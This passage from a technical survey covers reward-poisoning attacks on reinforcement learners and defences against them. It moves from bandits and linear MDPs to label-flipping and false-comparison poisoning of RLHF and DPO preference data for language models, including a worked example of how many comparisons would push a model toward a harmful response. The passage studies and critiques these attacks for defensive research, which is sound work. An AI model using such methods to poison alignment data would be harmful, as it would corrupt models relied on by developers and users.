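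A longer first stage gives a better estimate but raises the attack's cost and leaves the learner with more false data. Against LinUCB, the best length is about $\sqrt T$ rounds, and the total cost is of order $T^{3/4}$. Against an algorithm designed to tolerate corrupted rewards, the cost is of order $T^{4/5}$.

The attack on LinUCB also has to undo the false rewards for the target arm, and it does so with a single reward. In a run of a million rounds, the first stage lasts about 1,000 rounds. If the attacker had raised the target's reward by 0.5 each time, the correcting reward would be about −500, which would be easy to notice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a learner could detect the change in rewards between the stages.

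Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use a similar two-stage attack on linear MDPs and spread the correction over many steps. With a first stage of about $\sqrt T$ episodes, their bound on the total cost is of order

$$d^{3/2}H^{5/2}S\,T^{3/4},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The bound depends on a long list of conditions:

- The learner must be of the UCRL type and must satisfy an assumed regret bound that allows for the false data from the first stage.
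- The attacker must have a set of states that contains every starting state and that no action can leave.
- The data must cover the features well enough for accurate estimates.
- Both stages must find a gap of order $1/S$, and a suitable schedule of corrections must exist.

If either stage fails to find a gap, the algorithm returns "non-attackable". As the paper notes, this means only that this construction failed with the available data, so a different attack might still work.

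The bound is also loose. With 20 states, 10 features and 10 steps, the factor in front of $T^{3/4}$ is about 200,000. Even without the hidden constants, the bound exceeds the largest possible total change, $HT$, until training exceeds $10^{17}$ episodes. The bound establishes a rate of growth, but it can't be used to estimate the total change a realistic attack would need.

### Experiments with learned features

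Few practical environments are linear MDPs. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues therefore used CTRL, which trains neural networks to find features that make an environment approximately linear. They then solved the program with those features and attacked a learner to test the prediction.

In the three main control tasks, the attacker wanted to make a simulated two-legged robot (Half-Cheetah) run backwards, a car climb the wrong hill, and a pendulum stay at 90 degrees instead of upright. Another test used FrozenLake, a small grid world. For each task, the experiment included 100 learned versions that the program classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust, with up to 20,000 episodes of training.

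The paper used two tests of success. The cost test compared the total reward change with a straight line fitted to its early growth and counted a total below the line as sublinear. The behaviour test checked whether the agent ended up doing roughly what the attacker wanted. The table shows how often each test's result matched the prediction.

| Task | Predicted vulnerable: cost | Predicted vulnerable: behaviour | Predicted robust: cost | Predicted robust: behaviour |
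|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |

On the three control tasks, the attacker achieved its goal in 97 to 100% of the versions that the program classed as vulnerable. Attacks failed, by one test or the other, in 88 to 95% of the versions it classed as robust. The program clearly separates easy cases from hard ones. The theorem rules out every low-cost attack, but the accuracy tests used only the paper's own white-box attack, so the robust results are weaker evidence for the theorem.

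The behaviour test was also lenient. A negative average speed counted as success in Half-Cheetah, and in FrozenLake the attack counted as successful if the agent failed to reach the original goal, which can happen without the agent having learned the target policy.

A larger difficulty is that every task appears in both groups. CTRL's training is random, so different runs on the same task produce different features, and the program may classify one version as vulnerable and another as robust. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues repeated the training, with early stopping and hand-tuned settings, until they had enough versions of each kind. The classification therefore applies to a set of learned features, not to the robot or the car. If robust versions came more often from unfinished training, some attacks may have failed because the features were too poor for the agent to learn the target behaviour.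 The researchers caution that their prediction may not hold in the original environment.

They also tested how errors affect the program's classifications, using artificial linear MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions. With noise added to the reward parameters, the program was still correct in at least 98% of clear cases. When $\varepsilon^*$ was within 0.1 of zero, accuracy fell from 98% without noise to 60% at the highest noise level. Errors in the transition probabilities never changed the classification, but even small errors in the features often did. An attacker or defender would have to learn these features in a realistic environment.

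## Defences against minimal reward attacks, 2021 to 2026

An agent that suspects a minimal attack can narrow down what the true rewards were, because only some reward functions could have been changed minimally into the one it sees. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic built a defence on this idea in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, first released in 2021 and published in final form in 2023.

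The attacker solves the planning-agent problem described earlier, with the $\ell_2$ norm and a score margin of $\varepsilon$. The agent receives the poisoned rewards $\hat r$ and the correct transition probabilities. Its goal is to find a policy that scores well under the true rewards, which it never observes.

### Working backwards from the poisoned rewards

The paper illustrates the defence with an example that has one state and seven actions. The attacker wants the agent to take the fourth action, with a margin of 1.

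| Action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 10 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Poisoned reward | 7 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 7 |

The agent sees only the bottom row. The fourth action is now best, so it must be the target. Actions 1 and 7 trail it by exactly 1, and the others trail by more. Lowering a reward further than the margin requires would be a waste, so the rewards for actions 2, 3, 5 and 6 must be true. If the attacker lowered action 1 by $x$ and action 7 by $y$, the smallest $\ell_2$ attack also raised the target by exactly $x+y$. The true rewards were therefore

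$$7+x,\quad 4,\quad 6,\quad 8-x-y,\quad 1,\quad 5,\quad 7+y$$

for some $x, y \ge 0$. The agent can't tell that $x$ was 3 and $y$ was 2, but it knows which rewards the attacker could have raised and which it could have lowered.

The same reasoning works with several states. Let $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of discounted time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\Theta$ contain every pair $(s,a)$ whose neighbour policy $\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}$ trails the target by exactly $\varepsilon$. The plausible true rewards are

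$$r = \hat r + \sum_{(s,a)\in\Theta}\alpha_{s,a}\big(\psi^{\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}} - \psi^{\pi^\dagger}\big), \qquad \alpha_{s,a}\ge 0.$$

The rewards that make the attack succeed form a region with flat sides, and the attacker picks the point in it nearest the true rewards. The direction from that point back to the true rewards is perpendicular to the side the point is on or, if the point is at a corner, lies between the perpendiculars of the sides that meet there.

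Each $\psi$ sums to 1, so the differences in the formula sum to zero and a minimal $\ell_2$ attack leaves the average of the reward table unchanged, which makes it harder for simple filters to detect. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) protect an agent that controls a simulated wireless network by clipping extreme rewards and filtering out statistical anomalies. They report that this preserves performance under attack, and they criticise the theoretical defences as often requiring too much computation. But in the seven-action example, the poisoned rewards lie within the original range, with the same mean and a slightly smaller spread, so such a filter would probably not detect them.

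### Choosing a policy for the worst case

The agent looks for the policy whose lowest score over all plausible rewards is as high as possible:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{r\ \text{plausible}}\ \rho^\pi(r).$$

With the formula for plausible rewards, the score of a policy becomes

$$\rho^\pi(r) = \rho^\pi(\hat r) + \sum_{(s,a)\in\Theta}\alpha_{s,a}\,\Gamma_{s,a}(\pi), \qquad \Gamma_{s,a}(\pi) = \big\langle \psi^{\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}} - \psi^{\pi^\dagger},\ \psi^\pi\big\rangle,$$

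where the angle brackets mean multiplying entry by entry and adding up. If any $\Gamma_{s,a}(\pi)$ is negative, a large enough $\alpha_{s,a}$ makes the true score as low as one likes. If none is negative, the worst case is $\alpha = 0$, and the true score is at least the poisoned one. The agent should therefore maximise the poisoned score subject to $\Gamma_{s,a}(\pi)\ge 0$ for every pair in $\Theta$.

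The objective, these constraints and the balance equations that $\psi^\pi$ must satisfy are all linear in $\psi^\pi$, so this is a linear program. The agent then takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\psi(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\psi(s,a')$. The true score of this policy is at least its poisoned score, which the agent can compute, and no other policy has a higher worst-case score.

In the seven-action example, the constraints require the agent to take actions 1 and 7 each at least as often as action 4. Action 4 has the highest poisoned reward, so the agent takes it as often as the constraints allow, a third of the time, and splits the rest equally between the other two. Its poisoned score is $(7+8+7)/3 \approx 7.33$. Its true score, $(10+3+9)/3$, is the same because the attacker raised the reward for action 4 by as much as it lowered the other two rewards combined. An undefended agent would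 earn a true reward of 3, and the best action earns 10.

The noisy two-state example gives a similar result (this calculation is not in the paper). If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent starts in either state with equal probability, a defended agent that sees rewards poisoned in favour of moving moves half the time and otherwise stays. Its true score is 0.5, compared with 0 for the target policy and 1 for the best policy.

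A cruder defence is to never take the target policy's actions. Under any $\ell_p$ norm with finite $p$, a minimal attack never raises the reward for a non-target action, because undoing that change would make the attack smaller and it would still work. The true score of a policy that avoids the target's actions is therefore at least its score under the poisoned rewards. In the example, such an agent could take action 1, which has a guaranteed reward of 7 and a true reward of 10. The linear program has a better guarantee here but a lower true score.

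### What the agent must know about the attack

The inference depends on how the attacker measures cost. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic worked out what the agent can achieve with different knowledge.

| The agent knows that the attacker minimises | Worst-case guarantee | Finding the best defence |
|---|---|---|
| the $\ell_1$ norm | Yes | Convex program |
| the $\ell_2$ norm | Yes | Linear program |
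| some $\ell_p$ norm with finite $p$ | Yes | NP-hard |
| the $\ell_\infty$ norm | Not always | NP-hard |
| an unknown cost, possibly a constant | No | None exists |

The $\ell_\infty$ norm makes defence difficult because it measures only the largest change to any reward. Suppose three actions tie for second place in a one-state problem. The attacker may have lowered the reward of one by $c$ and raised the rewards of the other two by $c$ without increasing the norm. To be safe whichever one it lowered, the agent would have to take each of the three actions at least half the time, which is impossible.

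### How much the defence saves

A high worst-case score doesn't mean that the agent does better than the target policy in every case. The 2021 version of the paper compares the two directly. Let the loss of a policy be the difference between its true score and the best possible one. If actions don't affect which state comes next, the defended agent's loss is at most

$$\max\Big\{|S|\,\varepsilon,\ \ \tfrac12\,(\text{loss of the target}) + \tfrac{2|S|-1}{2}\,\varepsilon\Big\}.$$

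In the seven-action example this gives 4, and the actual loss is 2.67, compared with 7 for the target.

No defence can improve on the factor of one half in general. If many actions tie for second place after the attack, any one of them may have been the best before it. Suppose the attacker lowered that action's reward by $c$ and raised the target's by $c$. The target's true reward is then about $2c$ below the best, while an agent that chooses at random among the tied actions usually gets $c$ below the best. When actions do affect transitions, the defended agent can do worse than the target policy. For some poisoned rewards, there are plausible true rewards under which its loss exceeds the target policy's by an arbitrarily large amount, although its own guarantee still holds.

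In simulations, the defence recovered part of the loss caused by the attack. On the four-state chain from Rakhsha and colleagues' experiments, the best policy scored 0.34, the target policy −0.42 and the defence policy 0.03. The defended agent followed the target in three states and usually took the other action in the fourth. The defence also improved on the target in the navigation task and in a version of Ma and colleagues' first maze, if the agent did not underestimate the margin. With 100 states, the defence took 1.83 seconds to compute and the attack took 0.13 seconds.

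Noise weakens the defence because the agent has to recognise exact ties. In the experiments, the agent counted a neighbour policy as tied if the target policy's lead over it was within 0.0001 of the margin. Random noise added to the rewards after the attack hid many of the ties and did more harm than noise added before it. A tolerance of 0.1 helped in noisy conditions but lowered the score without noise, because the agent then hedged against attacks on actions whose rewards the attacker had not changed.

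### When the agent misjudges the margin

The agent does not need to know $\varepsilon$ exactly. After an attack, $\varepsilon$ equals the target's smallest lead over any neighbour in the poisoned rewards, so the agent can calculate it. To decide whether an attack has occurred, the agent needs an upper limit $\varepsilon_D$ on the margins it considers plausible.

If the limit is too low, the agent concludes that nobody has changed the rewards and adopts the target. A high limit makes the agent hedge unnecessarily when the rewards are genuine. If it sees the true rewards from the example, where action 1 leads action 7 by 1, and uses a limit of 2, it splits its time between the two actions and earns 9.5 instead of 10. Missing the attack would reduce its earnings by 4.33, so in this example a cautious agent should set the limit high.

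An attacker who knows the limit can choose a margin just above it. With a limit of 2, this defeats the defence entirely in the example. The agent goes back to earning 3, and the $\ell_2$ size of the reward change rises by only 13%, from 6.16 to about 6.98. An agent with no upper limit can't be fooled in this way, but it hedges even when nobody is attacking.

A more serious weakness is that the attack need not be minimal. Suppose the attacker raises action 4 to 8 as before, lowers actions 1 and 7 to 6.9 instead of 7, and raises action 3 from 6 to 7 as a decoy. The cost is 6.33, less than 3% above the minimum. The agent now finds that only action 3 trails action 4 by exactly the margin, and divides its time between the two. It calculates that it is guaranteed a score of 7.5 but earns 4.5. This attack is not in the paper, which discusses the choice of a larger margin and leaves other strategic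 attacks to future work.

### Learning the margin from repeated attacks

*Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) studies an attacker and a defender who both learn over $T$ rounds, with a new reward function in each round. In each round, the attacker picks a margin and the defender picks a guess at it, $\theta$, from $D$ candidates. The defender then sees the poisoned rewards, computes a policy from them and learns that policy's true score. The attacker has no budget limit and sees the defender's policy and strategy after each round. The defender therefore learns the defence parameter online, but still plans with a complete reward table within each round.

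For rewards that may change arbitrarily between rounds, the defender uses Exp3, a bandit algorithm in which each candidate $\theta$ is an arm. Regret compares its total score with that of the best fixed $\theta$ in hindsight, and is at most of order

$$\sqrt{T\,D\ln D}.$$

Ignoring constant factors, this is about 770 with 20 candidates and 10,000 rounds, or less than 0.08 per round on a scale from 0 to 1. No method can do better than order $\sqrt T$ here, even if it sees the true rewards and the attacker's strategy after every round.

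If the reward functions are independent draws from one distribution and the defender does get that extra feedback, a second algorithm does better. Its regret grows like $\log T$ against a fixed margin. It grows like $T^{1/4}$ against an attacker that uses Hedge, a standard method that shifts probability towards choices that have done well, and like $T^{1/3}$ against a wider class of learning attackers, ignoring logarithmic factors.

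Nika and colleagues also show that a defender that ignores the poisoned rewards and relies on past true rewards can have regret proportional to $T$, because the current round's true rewards may differ from past ones and the poisoned rewards carry information about them. The same can happen to a defender that sees the poisoned rewards but doesn't know which of two attack methods produced them.

In the navigation task, regret kept growing linearly for an undefended agent and for one that always guessed a margin of 0.5. Learning directly which of the 512 policies to use was very slow, whereas Exp3 had only 20 margins to compare. The direct method was infeasible in the maze, which has about 69 billion policies.

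These guarantees are relative to the best fixed guess, which may itself do badly. The comparison also holds the attacker's margins fixed, although an adaptive attacker might have responded differently to a different defender. Most importantly, the defender still has to know the form of the attack. The experiments used only the minimal $\ell_2$ attack, so they didn't test anything like the decoy. Work on certified robustness has had a similar gap, since most certificates cover only an attacker who alters the data once, before training. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, by Park, Fazel and Dvijotham, extends such certificates to attackers who adapt as learning goes on.

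### Corruption budgets and the price of a target

Some learners tolerate any form of interference, as long as there isn't too much of it. In *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019) consider an agent that learns over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. An adversary corrupts $C$ of the episodes, choosing their rewards and transitions freely. The agent doesn't know $C$ or which episodes are corrupted.

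Optimistic learners such as UCRL are easy to manipulate if the corruption comes early. The robust method runs several learners in parallel with increasing tolerance for corruption. The less tolerant ones find good actions quickly, and the more tolerant ones correct their mistakes. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T=KH$ steps, regret is at most

$$(C+1)\Big(\min\big\{\sqrt{SAT},\ G\big\} + AS(C+S)\Big),$$

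apart from logarithmic factors and powers of $H$. $G$ depends on the gaps between Q-values and can be small when bad actions are clearly bad. *Can In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pursues the same goal by training a transformer to carry out a corruption-tolerant learning algorithm on the record of its recent steps.

A regret bound of this kind implies a minimum number of episodes that an attacker must corrupt to force a target policy. Suppose the target policy's return per episode is $g$ lower than that of the best policy under the true rewards. An agent that follows the target in nearly all of $K$ episodes has regret of about $gK$. Since the agent's regret is guaranteed to stay within the bound, the attacker must corrupt enough episodes for the bound to reach $gK$.

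Lykouris and colleagues describe a simpler learner whose tolerance for corruption is easy to calculate. Its regret stays at the usual order $\sqrt T$ as long as the number of corrupted episodes, $C$, is below $\sqrt{T/(SA)}$. With 20 states, 5 actions and a million steps, an attacker who corrupts fewer than about 100 episodes can't be sure of forcing a suboptimal target in the long run.

The table applies the same argument to other bounds, with $g = 0.1$ and a million episodes. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the factors for states, actions and episode length, so the last column shows only how strongly its values depend on the form of the bound. The third row uses Wei and Luo's bound for environments that change from time to time, and counts each corrupted episode as two changes.

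| Learner | Simplified regret bound | Growth of the minimum price | Corrupted episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues, tabular | $C\sqrt K + C^2$ | $\sqrt K$ | 92 |
| Lykouris and colleagues, linear MDP | $C^2\sqrt K + C\sqrt K$ | $K^{1/4}$ | 10 |
| Wei and Luo | $\sqrt{2CK}$ | $K$ | 5,000 |

Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first bound for tabular episodic learning in which corruption adds to the regret rather than multiplying it. Without the term $C\sqrt K$, the attack in the first row would need corruption of at least about 315, even if $C^2$ remained. Their method is computationally inefficient. They also object to measuring corruption by the number of corrupted episodes, because this treats a tiny change to one reward like the falsification of a whole episode.

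A corruption requirement proportional to $K$ is compatible with the sublinear non-target-only attack because, as with bandits, the two results measure corruption differently. The changes the attack actually makes have a sublinear total size, but it corrupts all $K$ episodes if one counts every episode whose reward function differs from the true one. The linear requirement therefore offers no protection against an attacker who can see what the agent does before changing the reward. Rangi and colleagues' lower limit of order $\sqrt K$ still applies to such attackers.

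The environment can also protect an agent. Zhang and colleagues showed that large gaps between Q-values can do this if each reward change is capped. Shared features can also protect the agent if they make a target policy clearly fail the test of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues.

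## When rewards are learned from human comparisons, 2025 to 2026

For many tasks, nobody can write down a suitable reward function. Developers of language models instead show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The learner infers what people want from these comparisons, so an attacker has no reward numbers to alter. The attacker can instead add false comparisons or reverse the outcomes of genuine ones, and the size of the attack is the number of comparisons added or reversed.

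Learners usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ depends on the difference in reward:

$$\Pr(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

A lead of 1 gives a probability of 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward function to the comparisons and then trains a policy on it, usually with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\mu$, such as the model before this training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward function and fits the policy to the comparisons directly. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, both methods aim for a policy that gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ a probability proportional to

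$$\mu(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

### Adding comparisons

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study an attacker who knows the environment and the learner. Given genuine comparisons $\bar D$, the attacker looks for the smallest set $D$ of false ones that brings the learned policy close to the target:

$$\min_D\ |D| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\pi^\dagger - L(\bar D\cup D,\ \mu)\|_1 \le \varepsilon.$$

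Here $L$ is the learner, and the norm measures the difference in action probabilities. If $\bar D$ is empty, the attacker writes the whole data set. Otherwise, the attacker's data has to outweigh the data already in $\bar D$.

An RLHF learner without the penalty adopts the best policy for its fitted rewards, so the target must again be deterministic. Nika and colleagues reuse the result that a target policy only has to beat its neighbour policies. This condition gives linear inequalities in the reward parameters.

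With no genuine data, one false comparison can be enough. Suppose the only comparison in the two-state example favours always moving, starting from A, over always staying in A. (This calculation is not in the paper.) A learner with a separate reward for each state-action pair assigns positive rewards to moving, a negative reward to staying in A and zero to staying in B, so always moving is the best policy. If the data already contain 100 genuine comparisons of the same two behaviours, all favouring staying, the attacker must add 101 copies of the false comparison or reverse 51 of the genuine ones.

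The penalty for leaving the reference policy makes the size of the fitted rewards matter too. Let $\omega$ be the reward parameters and $z_i$ the difference in features between the preferred and rejected behaviours in comparison $i$. The learner minimises

$$\sum_i \log\big(1+e^{-\omega^\top z_i}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\omega\|^2,$$

where $\lambda$ discourages large parameters. At the minimum, the pull of the $\lambda$ term towards zero balances the push from the comparisons, so

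$$\lambda\|\omega\|^2 = \sum_i \frac{x_i}{1+e^{x_i}}, \qquad x_i = \omega^\top z_i.$$

Comparisons between nearly identical behaviours have little effect, and so do comparisons whose outcome the learner already expects. Each term on the right is at most about 0.278, a maximum reached when $x_i$ is about 1.28, so the attacker needs at least $\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2/0.278$ comparisons to teach parameters $\omega^\dagger$ from scratch. Nika and colleagues construct a data set of this size, rounded up, by copying a single comparison. With $\lambda=1$ and $\|\omega^\dagger\|=10$, the data set has 360 copies.

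The construction assumes that the attacker can find two behaviours with any feature difference it needs. The bound also grows quickly when there are genuine data. For a learner that chooses single responses, it is

$$\frac{\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2 + 2\bar n\|\omega^\dagger\|}{0.278},$$

where $\bar n$ is the number of genuine comparisons. In the same example, 1,000 genuine comparisons raise it to about 72,000. This is enough even if every genuine comparison opposes the target as strongly as possible, so a real attack might need far fewer.

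### RLHF and DPO compared

For DPO, Nika and colleagues consider log-linear policies, whose probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta^\top\psi(x,y)}$ for known features $\psi$. If $\theta_\mu$ and $\theta^\dagger$ are the parameters of the reference and target policies, the number of comparisons needed from scratch is about

$$\frac{\lambda\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_\mu\|^2}{0.278},$$

less a small allowance for the tolerance. They conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack, relative to RLHF, as the target moves further from the reference policy.

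That conclusion needs qualifying. If both methods use the same features, the RLHF attacker needs $\omega^\dagger = \beta(\theta^\dagger-\theta_\mu)$, which also grows with the distance to the target. With no genuine data and the same $\lambda$, DPO then requires about $1/\beta^2$ times as many false comparisons as RLHF, regardless of that distance. With genuine data, the ratio in the theorem rises with distance but never exceeds $1/\beta^2$. When $\beta \ge 1$, the ratio is therefore at most 1 and can't show that DPO is harder to attack.

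The DPO lower bound also subtracts $\bar n$, so it is useless when there are many genuine comparisons. With 100,000 of them and $\lambda=1$, the bound is positive only if the target's parameters are more than 167 away from the reference policy's. Each response's feature vector has length at most 1, so such a distance could change the odds between two responses by a factor of up to $e^{334}$. The assumption of a distant target therefore seems very restrictive for large data sets, although Nika and colleagues describe it as "not restrictive".

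### Reversing labels

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) considers an attacker who can only reverse the outcomes of comparisons in a fixed data set. The learner uses DPO with a log-linear policy, and the attacker knows the policy's features. Yang and colleagues criticise the earlier attack by Nika and colleagues for needing a number of false comparisons proportional to the size of the original data set, although Nika and colleagues proved only that this many are enough.

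Measuring the size of an attack is simpler for labels than for rewards, because every reversal changes a label by the same amount. If the attacker reverses $K$ labels and each reversal has size 1, the $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$ norms of the change are both $K$, the $\ell_2$ norm is $\sqrt K$ and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is 1. The attack with the fewest reversals therefore minimises the first three norms. An attacker who can change only a few labels also can't compensate by changing each one more.

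The analysis uses the gradient of the learner's loss, which is zero at the final learned policy. If the learner gives probability $p$ to a recorded outcome, the comparison pushes the policy towards the winner with strength $\beta(1-p)$. Reversing the comparison makes it push towards the loser with strength $\beta p$. The total change is $\beta$ for any $p$, so reversing comparison $i$ always shifts the gradient by the same vector $v_i$, found by subtracting the loser's features from the winner's and multiplying the result by $\beta$.

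To teach $\theta^\dagger$, the attacker must choose a set $F$ of comparisons whose vectors cancel the clean gradient $g^\dagger$ at the target:

$$\min_F\ |F| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in F}v_i = -g^\dagger.$$

The attacker either reverses a label or leaves it alone, so the problem is not a convex program like the one for batch rewards. Even deciding whether a suitable set of labels to reverse exists is NP-hard. A data set with $n$ comparisons allows at most $2^n$ attacks, so most targets cannot be reached exactly. Yang and colleagues therefore also accept a sum within $\varepsilon$ of $-g^\dagger$. This puts the learned parameters within $\varepsilon/m$ of the target parameters, where $m$ is the smallest curvature of the loss.

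Since no $v_i$ is longer than $2\beta$, the attacker must reverse at least $(\|g^\dagger\|-\varepsilon)/(2\beta)$ labels. A sharper test takes directions into account. If no vector is longer than $B$ and the cosine between any two is at most $c$ in absolute value, $K$ reversals can't succeed when

$$(\|g^\dagger\|-\varepsilon)^2 > B^2\big(K + cK(K-1)\big).$$

For example, with $B=1$, $c=0.2$, $\varepsilon=0$ and a gradient of length 6, the attacker needs at least 12 reversals, whereas considering only the gradient's length would allow 6. Varied comparisons offer some protection because their effects don't add up efficiently.

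Yang and colleagues propose two search methods. The first looks for a combination of vectors close to $-g^\dagger$ and adds a penalty for each vector used. The penalty must be large to guarantee that no label counts twice, but small to guarantee that the method recovers the smallest set of reversals. In the synthetic test, the first guarantee required a penalty parameter of at least 1.69 and the second required one below about 0.68, so no value satisfied both. The method still found almost all the right labels when the penalty was small.

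The second method is greedy, and its guarantee covers only a few reversals unless the vectors point in very different directions. On a random subset of Stanford Human Preferences, a public data set, the guarantee covered one reversal. On a subset chosen for its variety, it covered two, although the test used ten reversals. The method did better on the varied subset, which is consistent with the theory. Variety also makes large shifts harder to achieve and the responsible labels easier to identify.

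Both methods, run on the same 50 real comparisons, found the seven reversals that the researchers had used to define the target. Retraining on the altered data produced a policy at an $\ell_1$ distance of 0.224 from the one learned from clean data. The experiments don't show how many reversals an attacker would need for a target of its own choosing, because every target came from a known set of reversals. Every experiment also had at least as many features as comparisons, from 20 comparisons with 64 features to 401 with 768. With that many features, the equation for an exact attack almost certainly has only one solution, which ordinary linear algebra can find. The harder problem of choosing the smallest of many successful attacks arises when comparisons greatly outnumber features.

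### More labels than features

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, had already studied that case by letting labels take fractional values. Let $p_i$ be the probability that an annotator prefers the first response in comparison $i$, and let the columns of $\Phi$ be the feature differences. A learner that fits a linear reward to fixed features uses the labels only through the product $\Phi p$, much as the batch learner used only average rewards. If some attack produces labels $p_A$, the cheapest attack with the same effect solves

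$$\min_p\ \|p-p_0\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Phi p = \Phi p_A,\quad 0\le p_i\le 1,$$

where $p_0$ holds the original probabilities. This is a convex program, and a linear one under $\ell_1$. It has one equation per feature and one unknown per comparison, so a large data set gives the attacker many equivalent attacks to choose from.

More features can therefore increase the amount of poisoning needed to teach a given reward function. When rewards are learned from comparisons, sharing a few features reduces the poisoning needed for the targets that are possible, whereas in the linear MDPs discussed earlier it could protect the learner by making some targets impossible.

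Kusaka and colleagues tested the program on an existing attack that reverses 5% of the labels to make a language model write longer responses. The program cut the number of reversals by 20 to 30%, depending on the model, on a data set of 160,800 comparisons, and by 8 to 13% on one with 73,907. It made no reduction on a small data set with fewer training comparisons than features. Using fewer reversals sometimes weakened the attack. For one model on the largest data set, the average increase in response length fell from 55% to 27%. The theory doesn't rule this out, because the attacker has to round the fractional labels and these models' features change during training.

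### The pull of the reference policy

A reward attacker can make a planning agent adopt any deterministic policy. But a learner penalized for deviating from a reference policy never becomes deterministic if the reference policy isn't, and it never adopts a response to which the reference policy gives zero probability. The attacker's target must therefore be a set of probabilities, and how much the attacker must change depends on how far these are from the reference policy's probabilities.

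Suppose that a prompt has two responses, one safe and one harmful. The reference policy gives the harmful one 1% of the time, and the attacker wants at least 90%. The odds must rise by a factor of 891, so the harmful response needs a reward lead of $\beta\ln 891$, or $6.79\beta$. The table gives the number of false comparisons needed with no genuine data, and the number of reversals needed when 900 of 1,000 genuine comparisons favour the safe response. It assumes $\lambda=1$ and a separate parameter for each response. (These figures are a worked example and do not come from the papers.)

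| Learner | $\beta$ | Comparisons written from scratch | Reversals among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 0.1 | 2 | 564 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 101 | 598 |
| RLHF or DPO | 1 | 3,030 | Impossible |

With the stronger penalty, even 1,000 unanimous votes for the harmful response wouldn't be enough. The attacker could write more comparisons, but each new copy would have less effect because the learner would soon predict the outcome. If the attacker could use pairs with ideal feature differences, as Nika and colleagues assume, about 83 comparisons would be enough to attack RLHF, instead of 3,030. The stronger penalty would also make it harder for honest annotators to correct a bad reference policy.

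Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, measure this trade-off for an additional penalty on the distance between the learned and reference parameters. They combine the penalty with a defence that discards the $K$ comparisons with the largest feature differences, where $K$ is an upper limit on the number of reversals. Reversing these comparisons would shift the gradient most, and an attacker can't disguise them because reversing a comparison's label doesn't change the size of its feature difference.

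Their bound on the distance between the parameters learned from attacked and clean data is

$$\frac{\Delta+\lambda R}{m+\lambda},$$

where $\Delta$ bounds the gradient error that remains after the defence, $m$ is the curvature without the penalty, and $R$ is the radius of the region around the reference parameters in which training is assumed to stay. Raising $\lambda$ reduces the effect of the attack but adds a bias of its own. The bound improves only if it was above $R$ to begin with, and it never falls below $R$, so the case for the penalty rests mainly on the experiments.

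In those experiments, the attacker reversed 48,000 of 160,000 labels, a rate chosen as a severe test. When it reversed the comparisons with the largest feature differences, discarding them reduced the divergence from the clean policy from 0.155 to 0.018, and adding the penalty made the result worse. Against the greedy targeted attack, the penalty alone gave a divergence of 0.130, and discarding comparisons as well lowered it to 0.118. Across three data sets, the combined defence did better than ordinary DPO when the attacker reversed 20 to 30% of labels. At lower rates, discarding data and pulling the policy towards the reference policy could do more harm than the attack.
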